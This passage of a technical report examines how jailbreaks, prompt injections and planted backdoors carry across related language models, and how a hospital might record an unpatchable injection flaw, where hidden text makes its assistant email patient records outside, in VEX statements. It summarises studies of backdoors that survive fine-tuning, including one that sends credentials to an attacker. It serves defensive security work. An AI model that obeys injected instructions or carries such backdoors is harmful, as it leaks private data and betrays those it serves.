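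A derived model can also be less vulnerable than its descent suggests. Tan and colleagues tested a defence in which the company doing the fine-tuning first secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights without changing its answers. On four base models, transfer fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. This is surprising, because a jailbreak that works on the original also works on the rearranged copy until fine-tuning begins, so the result needs independent replication. A model treated this way would still descend from `base-8b`, but the rearrangement would probably hide this from Zhu and colleagues' weight comparison, which depends on the two models keeping their internal units in the same order.

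### Prompt injection crosses between developers

Prompt injection is a greater risk to the hospital than jailbreaks, because its assistant reads letters from outside and can send email. The evidence on whether related models share a weakness to prompt injection comes from different sizes of one model family, not from fine-tuned models.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, generated injections on Qwen3-4B, then tried the ones that had worked on it at least once, unchanged, on seven other models. The test covered 20 combinations of user task and attacker goal in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and messaging service. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the attacker's action.

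| Model under attack | Injections made for one task | Injections made to work across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

These injections transferred mostly within the Qwen family. But the larger Qwen3 models are not fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, so a search through their ancestors would not link them to it.

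*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found much more transfer between models from different developers. On average, 82.5% of the injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked the other models, and 88.8% hijacked DeepSeek-R1. Injections that hijacked DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Hofer and colleagues tried injections from a small, vulnerable model on stronger ones, while the benchmark's most transferable injections had already worked on a robust model. Hofer and colleagues' strings were mostly noise fitted to Qwen3-4B, whereas the benchmark used persuasion techniques that also work on people. The hospital should therefore test Deployment A against any published injection that works on a strong hosted model, even if its AI-BOM shows no connection between the two models.

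### Planted backdoors after further training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training aimed at removing unsafe behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

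Those experiments tested safety training, whereas most developers fine-tune a model to make it good at a task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, using three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the model send a file of credentials to an attacker when it encountered the trigger. Then they trained each model on harmless programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on worked examples followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks.

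Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs that contained the trigger. Zhan and colleagues also tested a version they had strengthened, without access to the developer's data, to survive such training.

| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
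| 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. With only 100 test inputs, a one-point change is a single success, so these small differences are not meaningful. In another test, which placed the trigger earlier in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance. None of the models carried out the attack on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

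A developer who compared the backdoored 30B model with published scores would have noticed a problem. The clean model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but only 6.7% after Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor. The clean 3B and 7B models solved none of the tasks, so the same comparison would not reveal a backdoor in them.

All three models come from one family, so the exact rates may not carry over to other families. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) supports the general finding with a different kind of backdoor, which made a model leak its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). After fine-tuning on an unrelated classification task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the new task, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the backdoor.

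If researchers published the trigger for a backdoor in `base-8b`, the hospital could test its own model for it. But if the backdoor worked only 7% of the time, as in two of Zhan and colleagues' models, ten attempts would miss it about half the time. The hospital would need 42 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Without the trigger, it would have to use a detector, and a lineage entry helps there too because it identifies the base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan that uses the base model's weights and works less well without them.

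A backdoor planted in `base-8b` can pass to the hospital's model, but one planted during the medical fine-tuning can't pass back to `base-8b`. If a backdoor turns up in the hospital's model, the hospital should check `medical-8b` and `base-8b` to find where it entered. If it entered with `medical-8b`, other fine-tunes of `base-8b` don't have it unless they also descend from `medical-8b`.

### Distillation and generated data

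In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a distilled model, the student, can pick up a trait from its teacher model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The trait passed mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

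Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. They found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and depended on the system prompt. Before training, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, this rose to 50.4% at the LoRA setting with the strongest effect, but only with the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it was 12.9%.

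This makes subliminal learning look fragile, at least in open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so it isn't clear whether the LoRA explanation covers those results. Testing for the effect may also take more than checking for the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a related trait alongside or instead of the teacher's.

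Models can come to share jailbreaks without sharing a base model. Angell and colleagues distilled three teachers into students from other families, for example Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, using only the teachers' answers to harmless requests. The students became more similar to their teachers, and jailbreaks made on the students then worked better on the teachers. They didn't measure transfer from teacher to student, but their similarity measure is symmetric, so the students probably also became more vulnerable to jailbreaks made on the teachers.

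An AI-BOM therefore needs more than the student's starting weights. It should record:

1. the student's own base model;
2. the teacher, meaning any model that wrote training data for the student;
3. the teacher's base model, because hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same one.

A teacher model is easy to overlook when nobody calls the process distillation. If the company behind `medical-8b` used another model to write some of its medical questions and answers, the dataset's entry should name that model.

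### Weaknesses the base model doesn't have

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data is harmless. *SafeGene* (2026) measured this on five model families and four tasks. On average across three safety benchmarks, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time on the original models and 39.9% after fine-tuning. In *NeST* (2026), the average attack success rate for ten fine-tuned models rose from 44.5% to 53.8%. Both papers propose a repair, which creates an incentive to choose settings where fine-tuning does damage. But the two increases are similar in size and appear across several kinds of model.

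Public fine-tunes vary more than these averages suggest. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared models from Hugging Face with the instruction-tuned model in each family, using 15 public benchmarks. Of seven derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B, six scored worse on safety, by 1.1 to 14.2 points, and one scored 6.2 points better. On average, the seven scored 3.1 points worse. Han and Takahashi report 4.9 because their mean includes the raw Llama 3.2 1B, from which the instruction-tuned model was derived. In the Qwen family, safety didn't fall on average, and the main loss was that models refused too many harmless requests.

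The worst of the seven, Aegis-SFT-DPO, scored close to the raw Llama model on three of the four measures, possibly because its developer started from the raw model rather than the instruction-tuned one. The names `Llama-3.2-1B` and `Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct` are easy to confuse, and a lineage entry that listed the second instead of the first would lead a deployer to expect safety training that the model never had.

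Other results confirm that the direction of change is hard to predict. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning could preserve, reduce or improve safety. Gemma got worse in all 11 categories of harm, Qwen's results were mixed, and Llama changed least. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that safety training survives fine-tuning better when the two use dissimilar data, which is a reason for an AI-BOM to list datasets as well as parent models.

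*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two base models and found that measured safety could change with the random seed alone. Two models with the same parent, data and settings would have the same lineage entry but might get different safety scores, so a test of one doesn't establish the result for the other.

Quantisation has similar effects. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes evidence that ordinary quantisation can erase safety behaviour while standard measures of language quality stay good, and that some vulnerabilities appear only at 4 bits. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work that found severe safety losses when models generated free text, as the assistant does for the hospital's staff. A multiple-choice test might not reveal these losses.

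An attacker can also exploit quantisation. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that somebody could publish a model that behaves well at full precision and maliciously once a user quantises it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF files. In Deployment A, the hospital could test `medical-8b` thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still run a harmful `medical-8b-q4`, even if the person who quantised it was honest. The hospital therefore has to test the quantised file itself.

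Weaknesses can survive model merging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that a jailbreak designed for a family of merged models kept working across six merging methods and on merges of more than two models. A merged model can inherit weaknesses from any of its parents, so a bill-of-materials entry that names only the main parent may omit the source of a weakness.

### What lineage justifies

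In practice, a base model's security warnings don't carry over to models derived from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one model with a flaw in how its file loads. The model had 24 fine-tuned children and appeared in 82 hosted applications on Hugging Face. Most of its variants had not been scanned, and several of the scanned ones triggered warnings about unsafe pickle files. Someone who downloaded a child would have had to look up its parent to find the parent's warnings. A lineage entry would let a program do that lookup. How much a deployer can then conclude depends on the weakness and on how widely researchers have tested it.

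| Reported about an ancestor | Where the evidence comes from | What descent justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Detailed rates from one family (Qwen); other backdoors also survived | A high prior probability, and testing descendants first |
| Jailbreak | Eight base models in five families | A moderately higher probability, and testing other models too |
| Prompt injection | Transfer among sizes of one family (Qwen); mixed results between developers | Testing every model that reads untrusted text |
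| Hidden trait passed by distillation | Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI models, but not Llama 3.1 | Testing students that share the teacher's base |
| No known weakness | Fine-tuning studies in several families, and quantisation studies | No conclusion about descendants |

Suppose an organisation runs 100 models, five of which descend from a base model with a newly reported jailbreak. If the jailbreak transferred at the rates for Llama 2 13B, it would work on about three of the five descendants and about 35 of the other 95 models. The descendants are the best place to start, but testing only those would miss more than 90% of the vulnerable models. Unrelated models would almost certainly not share a backdoor, so testing the five descendants for one would be enough if the lineage entries were complete, which they often aren't.

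A model's descent alone doesn't justify a VEX status of "affected" or "not affected". Fine-tuning may have weakened the flaw, and an unrelated model may have the same flaw. If the hospital needs to publish a statement about a backdoor in `base-8b` before it has tested `medical-8b-q4`, the accurate status is "under investigation".

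## What can "not affected" mean when a model has no fix?

For a model flaw, "not affected" can mean that the flaw has no way to cause harm in a particular deployment, even though the model still has it. The clearest example is the flaw that lets a hidden line in the letter make the hospital's assistant email a patient's record to an outside address.

Suppose the hospital wants to write a VEX statement about the flaw for Deployments A and B. It has no CVE to cite, so it invents an identifier, HOSPITAL-2026-001. CISA requires the statement to include or link to a description of the flaw. CISA designed VEX mainly for software vulnerabilities but accepts that it can cover other causes, so the rules don't exclude a weakness in a model's weights.

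The usefulness of a status depends largely on how the flaw is described. "The model sometimes obeys instructions in documents" is true of nearly every language model, so a status for it would be of very little use to a reader. "Hidden text in a retrieved document can make the assistant email patient data to an outside address" can be true of one product and false of another. The hospital should use the second description, but it would need a separate statement for other harms, such as hidden text that makes the assistant omit an allergy from a summary.

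### Trying the four statuses

"Affected" fits both deployments as they stand. CISA says the status means exploitable "subject to a variety of circumstances", so the statement's author isn't claiming that every attack works.

The assistant can be listed as "fixed" even when the model cannot. If the hospital removes the email tool in release 2.2, it can list that release as fixed, although 2.2 runs the same weights as 2.1. GitLab and Microsoft similarly repaired their prompt-injection flaws by changing the software around the model. The hospital can make this change in Deployment B without the provider's help. It should list only 2.2, rather than "2.2 and later", because a later release might restore the tool.

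"Under investigation" is a suitable status while the hospital is still testing, but it shouldn't become permanent for a flaw that no test can rule out.

"Not affected" needs a reason. None of CISA's five justifications holds for either deployment today, but some would after a change to the design.

| Justification | Why it fails for A and B now | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | Both use a language model | Replacing the model with ordinary keyword search |
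| Vulnerable code not present | The susceptibility is in the weights | Nothing the hospital can do to the model |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The model runs on every question and can call the email tool | By analogy, removing every route out of the hospital |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | Outsiders write some of the letters | Searching only documents that staff wrote |
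| Inline mitigations already exist | A filter misses some attacks | Blocking outside addresses in code that the model can't influence |

### Removing the route or the untrusted text

If the assistant cannot send anything outside the hospital, the model may still follow the hidden line, but the record stays inside. CISA's list has no exact label for this. The nearest is "Vulnerable code not in execute path", but the vulnerable part runs every time someone asks a question. CycloneDX's `requires_dependency` fits better because the attack depends on an outbound tool that the product lacks.

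The hospital would have to look for other ways data could leak before making this claim. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, the employee's browser leaked the data by automatically loading a web address that contained it. An assistant that displays images or links in its answers may therefore leak data even if it has no email tool.

The justification "Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary" would be true if the assistant searched only protocols written by hospital staff. The documentation for DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, calls this the hardest justification to defend because it depends on the whole trust boundary. It advises authors to state the boundary and to revisit the decision whenever the inputs change. In a hospital, the boundary could fail unnoticed if somebody pasted a supplier's leaflet into a protocol, because the assistant would again be reading text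 from outside.

Both claims describe the assistant's design, so the hospital can check them by reading its own configuration. They also stay true if the provider in Deployment B replaces the model, as long as the provider doesn't add its own tools or document sources.

"Vulnerable code not present" has no such counterpart for a model. CISA accepts the label when a component's version predates the defect, but no earlier release of the model was immune to hidden instructions, and the flaw isn't in a single function that someone could remove. Further training may make the model obey them less often, but that doesn't mean the flaw is absent.

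A planted backdoor is different. If somebody added it to `base-8b` in a known commit, a model derived from an earlier commit doesn't have it, and the justification has nearly its usual meaning.

### When a filter counts as a mitigation

The fifth justification, "inline mitigations already exist", is the one most likely to mislead people, because a supplier that has put a prompt-injection filter in front of its model will want to use it. CISA's definition requires the mitigation to completely prevent exploitation by "known attack vectors", and a filter that catches 95% of hidden instructions doesn't do that. CISA also requires that the attacker can't subvert the protection, but an attacker can subvert a filter by rewording an instruction until it passes.

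One of CISA's examples of an inline mitigation is code that sanitises input before it reaches the vulnerable function. In ordinary software, this can block every attack on the function. For example, if the function needs only digits, a check can reject everything else. There is no equally exact rule for identifying malicious sentences in a doctor's letter, so a filter that looks for them may miss some.

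The words "known attack vectors" also leave a loophole. A supplier whose filter blocked every published injection would arguably meet the definition until someone published another.

Some tools already use the label, or its CycloneDX relative, more loosely:

- The example in CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Exploitability* marks a billing application "not affected" by Log4j because of "extensive input validation". It uses the label `protected_by_mitigating_control`, which allows for partial protection, and it still encourages customers to upgrade.
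- Black Duck's *CycloneDX Data Fields*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, shows that a flaw marked "mitigated" in the scanner becomes "not affected" with that same label when exported.
- Docker's documentation for its container images uses "inline mitigations already exist" to mean that Docker has applied a patch.

The Black Duck mapping matters most for model flaws. If an analyst recorded prompt injection as "mitigated" because a filter was in place, the customer would receive a status of "not affected".

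A mitigation outside the model can meet the original definition. Suppose the mail server refuses any message from the assistant to an address outside the hospital, and nobody who uses the assistant can change that rule. Even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction it read, the server would still block the email. The hospital would need to check for internal mailboxes that forward automatically to outside accounts, but there is a finite number of mailboxes to check. Asking staff to approve each email is weaker protection, because people sometimes approve messages without reading them.

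An article on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, supports a more relaxed reading of "not affected". It argues that a protective default setting justifies the status because the supplier can reasonably expect users not to change it. It advises the supplier to state in the documentation that changing the setting creates a risk. Red Hat took the stricter view with its vLLM products. The stricter view seems right for an AI assistant, since customers add tools and document sources all the time, often for good reasons.

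### What 300 clean tests show

The hospital could instead try to justify "not affected" by testing. Suppose it writes 300 letters, each with a different hidden instruction, and for each letter asks the assistant a question that retrieves it. Twelve letters cause the assistant to email an outside address when the filter is off, and none do when it is on.

If 300 tests produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 0.01. This is the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

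A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. More tests would lower the bound:

| Tests with no success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
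| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column shows the worst case consistent with the tests at this confidence level. The real rate may be far lower, but the hospital would need to run about 6,000 clean tests to bring the worst case down to 5%, and repeat them after every change to the model or the prompt. Blocking outside addresses on the mail server takes an afternoon and supports a stronger claim.

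The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the hospital had written 30 letters and run each one ten times, it would have 300 results but only 30 different attacks. If each letter either always worked or always failed, the upper bound would be about 10%, not 1%.

An attacker can also change the attack between attempts, based on what has worked. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible hidden lines always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks a line at random has a 1% chance of success, but once a line works, the attacker can reuse it and will almost certainly succeed again. Sending the same failed letter 100 times would succeed less often than the calculation suggests, but an attacker has no reason to do that.

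In Deployment A, an attacker who knows which model the hospital runs can download it and practise in private, so the first letter that reaches the hospital may already work. In Deployment B, the attacker would have to practise through the provider's service, where the provider might notice.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the hospital took its 300 instructions from published collections, the filter's makers may have used the same ones. Tailored attacks may also be more successful. In 2025, Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks, which were designed to survive fine-tuning, worked far more often than those from a standard method.

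VEX authors had to decide how capable an attacker to assume long before they considered language models. Tom Alrich, a consultant who took part in the VEX working group, writes in *How do you account for hacker skill level in VEX?* (2023) that the group settled in 2021 on an attacker of average skill but never wrote this down. If suppliers assumed the most skilled attackers, almost every vulnerability would count as exploitable and VEX would have no purpose.

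That compromise works less well for hidden instructions, because an average attacker can copy a skilled attacker's letter without understanding why it works.

Alrich suggests letting cautious customers override a supplier's "not affected". For example, a security specialist at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, might accept only two of CycloneDX's nine justifications, `requires_dependency` and `code_not_present`, and have his software change the other seven to "affected". This would suit the hospital here, because an assistant with no outbound tool would keep its "not affected" status while one protected by a filter would lose it. The policy relies on suppliers filling in the justification, which Alrich doubts they will always do.

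### Proposals to extend VEX

Devashri Datta, a security architect at NVIDIA, has proposed adding more context to VEX for AI systems, in work she presents as independent research. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* describes two parts. The first is a safety relevance interpretation layer (SRIL), which consists of notes that a security team adds by hand to existing severity scores and VEX statements. The second is AIVEX, an extension to CycloneDX that would put those notes into machine-readable fields.

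SRIL adds four dimensions:

1. **Safety domain:** whether the vulnerable component serves a safety-critical function, such as a sensor in a self-driving vehicle.
2. **Lifecycle stage:** where in the AI system's life the flaw arises, since tampered training data carries a different risk from poor checking of inputs in use.
3. **Consequence:** how much harm exploitation would do in the real world, whatever the severity score.
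4. **Exploitability in context:** whether the deployment, the likely attackers and the system's exposure change the answer in the VEX statement.

SecurityWeek illustrates the idea with two flaws in one company. A back-office analytics dashboard has a remote code execution flaw with a severity score of 9.8. An autonomous delivery robot in a public warehouse has an input-validation bug in the software that combines its sensor readings, with a score of 5.2. A team that sorts by score would fix the dashboard first, though the robot could injure someone.

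The example is a fair criticism of sorting by severity alone, and the hospital had the same problem with its Mooncake and PyTorch alerts. But the robot's bug is an ordinary software flaw that a developer can patch, so the example doesn't help with a flaw that has no patch.

For Deployment A, the four dimensions would record that the assistant handles clinical documents, that the attack happens while the model is in use, that the attack would disclose patient records, and that outsiders can send text to the assistant. This would help the hospital decide how urgently to act. The fields that SecurityWeek lists for AIVEX cover model provenance, the attack surface in use, the safety domain and the lifecycle stage. None of them records how often an attack worked in tests or when somebody should repeat the tests.

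It also isn't clear what an AIVEX entry would describe. According to SecurityWeek, AIVEX covers the consequences of exploiting a vulnerability in an AI model, after VEX has been used to establish whether the CVE is exploitable. McCann, in *Why Traditional SBOMs Are No Longer Enough in the AI Age*, a 2026 interview with Datta, describes it as a way to record behavioural risks such as prompt injection and tool misuse. An extension that starts from a CVE would miss most of those risks, since they normally aren't assigned one.

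Datta told SecurityWeek that Flexera, a software management company, had adopted SRIL and would ship it to customers the following week. Datta also said that Anchore would include SRIL in its next version and that the CycloneDX working group had AIVEX "under active consideration". SecurityWeek quotes nobody from the three organisations, so these claims need independent confirmation. CycloneDX 1.7 has no dedicated fields for the four dimensions.

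*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes fields for AI vulnerability records, including the affected model, the root cause (such as an inherent model flaw or weak safeguards) and the privileges an attacker needs. These fields belong in a shared description of the flaw that many VEX authors could cite, which would require a database.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* treats a VEX assertion as a statement backed by evidence and valid only under certain runtime conditions and documented mitigations. A statement about a model flaw needs much the same thing, but the system gathers its evidence from software dependencies and doesn't test how a model behaves. In another of their papers, Radanliev and colleagues add an `inferenceContext` field to CycloneDX for settings such as quantisation, batch size and processor type. The hospital would want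 that field to include the system prompt too.

### A statement for Deployment A

The evidence supports "affected" for Deployment A. Outsiders can put text in front of the model, the email tool can reach outside addresses, and 12 of 300 letters worked with the filter off. The clean run with the filter on is worth recording, but it doesn't change the status. In CycloneDX, the core of the statement could look like this, with the file's header left out:

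```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [
    {
      "id": "HOSPITAL-2026-001",
      "source": { "name": "Hospital security team" },
      "cwes": [1427],
      "description": "Hidden text in a retrieved document can make the assistant email patient data to an outside address.",
      "recommendation": "Block outside addresses on the mail server, or remove the email tool.",
      "proofOfConcept": {
        "reproductionSteps": "300 letters, each with a different hidden instruction; one question per letter, new session each time.",
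        "environment": "medical-8b-q4@c41e; example-engine 0.9.2; system prompt 14; filter 3.2"
      },
      "analysis": {
        "state": "exploitable",
        "response": ["can_not_fix", "workaround_available"],
        "detail": "Applies while outside letters are searchable and the email tool can reach outside addresses. Filter off: 12 of 300 succeeded. Filter on: 0 of 300 (95% upper bound 1% per attempt, for attacks like these).",
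        "firstIssued": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z",
        "lastUpdated": "2026-10-07T09:00:00Z"
      },
      "affects": [
        {
          "ref": "assistant",
          "versions": [{ "version": "2.1", "status": "affected" }]
        }
      ],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "hospital:retest-by", "value": "2027-01-07" },
        { "name": "hospital:retest-on", "value": "change to model, prompt, engine, filter, tools or document sources" }
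      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

CycloneDX uses `exploitable` to mean "affected". `assistant` refers to the application in the ML-BOM shown earlier. The hospital would do better to keep the statement in a separate file that links to that ML-BOM, because it will probably update the statement more often than the component list.

Most of this uses existing fields. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* defines them for version 1.7, and CISA's format-neutral VEX elements cover much of the same information.

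| What the statement needs | CISA's VEX elements | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A name for a flaw without a CVE | Identifier created by the author, with a description | `id` and `description` |
| The kind of weakness | Description only | `cwes` |
| Model, prompt and filter versions | Product identifiers for some, notes for the rest | Text in `proofOfConcept` |
| Conditions and permissions | Free text in the status notes | Free text in `analysis` |
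| Test results | Free text in the status notes | Free text in `proofOfConcept` or `analysis` |
| What the user should do | Action statement | `recommendation` and `workaround` |
| Date of the last check | Last-updated time | `lastUpdated` |
| Expiry date or retest trigger | None | None, except through custom `properties` |

A person can understand the whole statement. A program can read the status, product and dates, but it can't tell that the flaw depends on the email tool, so it couldn't close the finding if the hospital removed the tool.

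The custom properties partly solve this. Ecma International encourages authors to register property names that would interest other people, but formal registration is optional. A group of suppliers could therefore agree on names for "retest by", "tools enabled" and "attempts and successes" without waiting for a new version of CycloneDX. Other software would ignore the names until its developers added support.

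Expiry is easier because the recipient can enforce it. CISA lets an author reaffirm a status by updating only its timestamp. The hospital could do this after each clean retest and set its scanner to treat any statement about a model as expired after three months without an update.

Deployment B would need the same statement with two changes. The hospital would give the provider's dated snapshot in place of the model's commit, and mark the provider's own filters as unknown. Since the provider can change those filters without notice, the hospital could not rely on a trigger such as "retest when the filter changes". It would have to retest on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and accept that the statement could be out of date between tests.

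### VEX or a risk assessment?

A statement like this stretches the intended use of VEX, and it's reasonable to ask whether VEX should cover model flaws. The alternative is a risk assessment, in which the hospital estimates how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do, decides what to change, and names someone who accepts the remaining risk.

The main argument for VEX is that many organisations can use the same statement. If a vendor sold the assistant to 200 hospitals, each would ask whether a hidden line in a letter could leak records, and under what settings. A risk assessment written for one hospital wouldn't answer that for the others. CISA also never meant a status to end the discussion. Its 2022 guidance describes statuses as a way to help users make informed decisions, and a conditional "affected" does that.

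The Open Source Security Foundation's *Signal in the Noise* (2026) draws on interviews with large software producers and open-source projects. It argues that VEX should describe exploitability and shouldn't serve as a policy tool for ignoring issues, which weighs against adding more to VEX. The paper is about ordinary software, but the same concern applies to AIVEX, whose outputs include "remediate now", "defer" and "monitor". Those are decisions about what to do, and a hospital and a dry cleaner might sensibly decide differently about the same flaw.

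OpenSSF also found that VEX still has problems with conventional software. Users have no common way to find statements, many judge a statement by where it is hosted, and mismatched product identifiers break automation. If scanners can't reliably match a curl vulnerability to a product, they are unlikely to handle a model, a prompt version and a list of permissions.

Suppliers adopted VEX largely to get rid of alerts, but "affected" statements about hidden instructions would add permanent ones. Security teams tend to start ignoring alerts like these.

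Liability could also keep such statements vague. A separate SecurityWeek article quotes Datta as saying that organisations hesitate to make exploitability assertions partly because of liability. A supplier that worries about writing "not affected" for a library may worry more about publishing that 12 of 300 attacks worked. OpenSSF reports that Cisco's contracts require VEX statements from its suppliers. Suppliers under such contracts will be tempted to answer "inline mitigations already exist".

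Conditional statements seem worth writing when one organisation supplies an assistant to another, as long as they stick to conditions the customer can check, such as which tools are on and who can add documents. The statements should include test results as supporting evidence, with the number of attempts and the versions tested. The customer's risk assessment should decide whether a 1% bound is acceptable for patient records, because the vendor doesn't know how many hostile letters the hospital receives or how sensitive the records are.

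The hospital built Deployments A and B for its own staff, so nobody outside would read its VEX statement. The risk assessment matters more to the hospital. The VEX entry would mainly keep the flaw in the same queue as the vLLM and PyTorch alerts, with a required date for reviewing it again.
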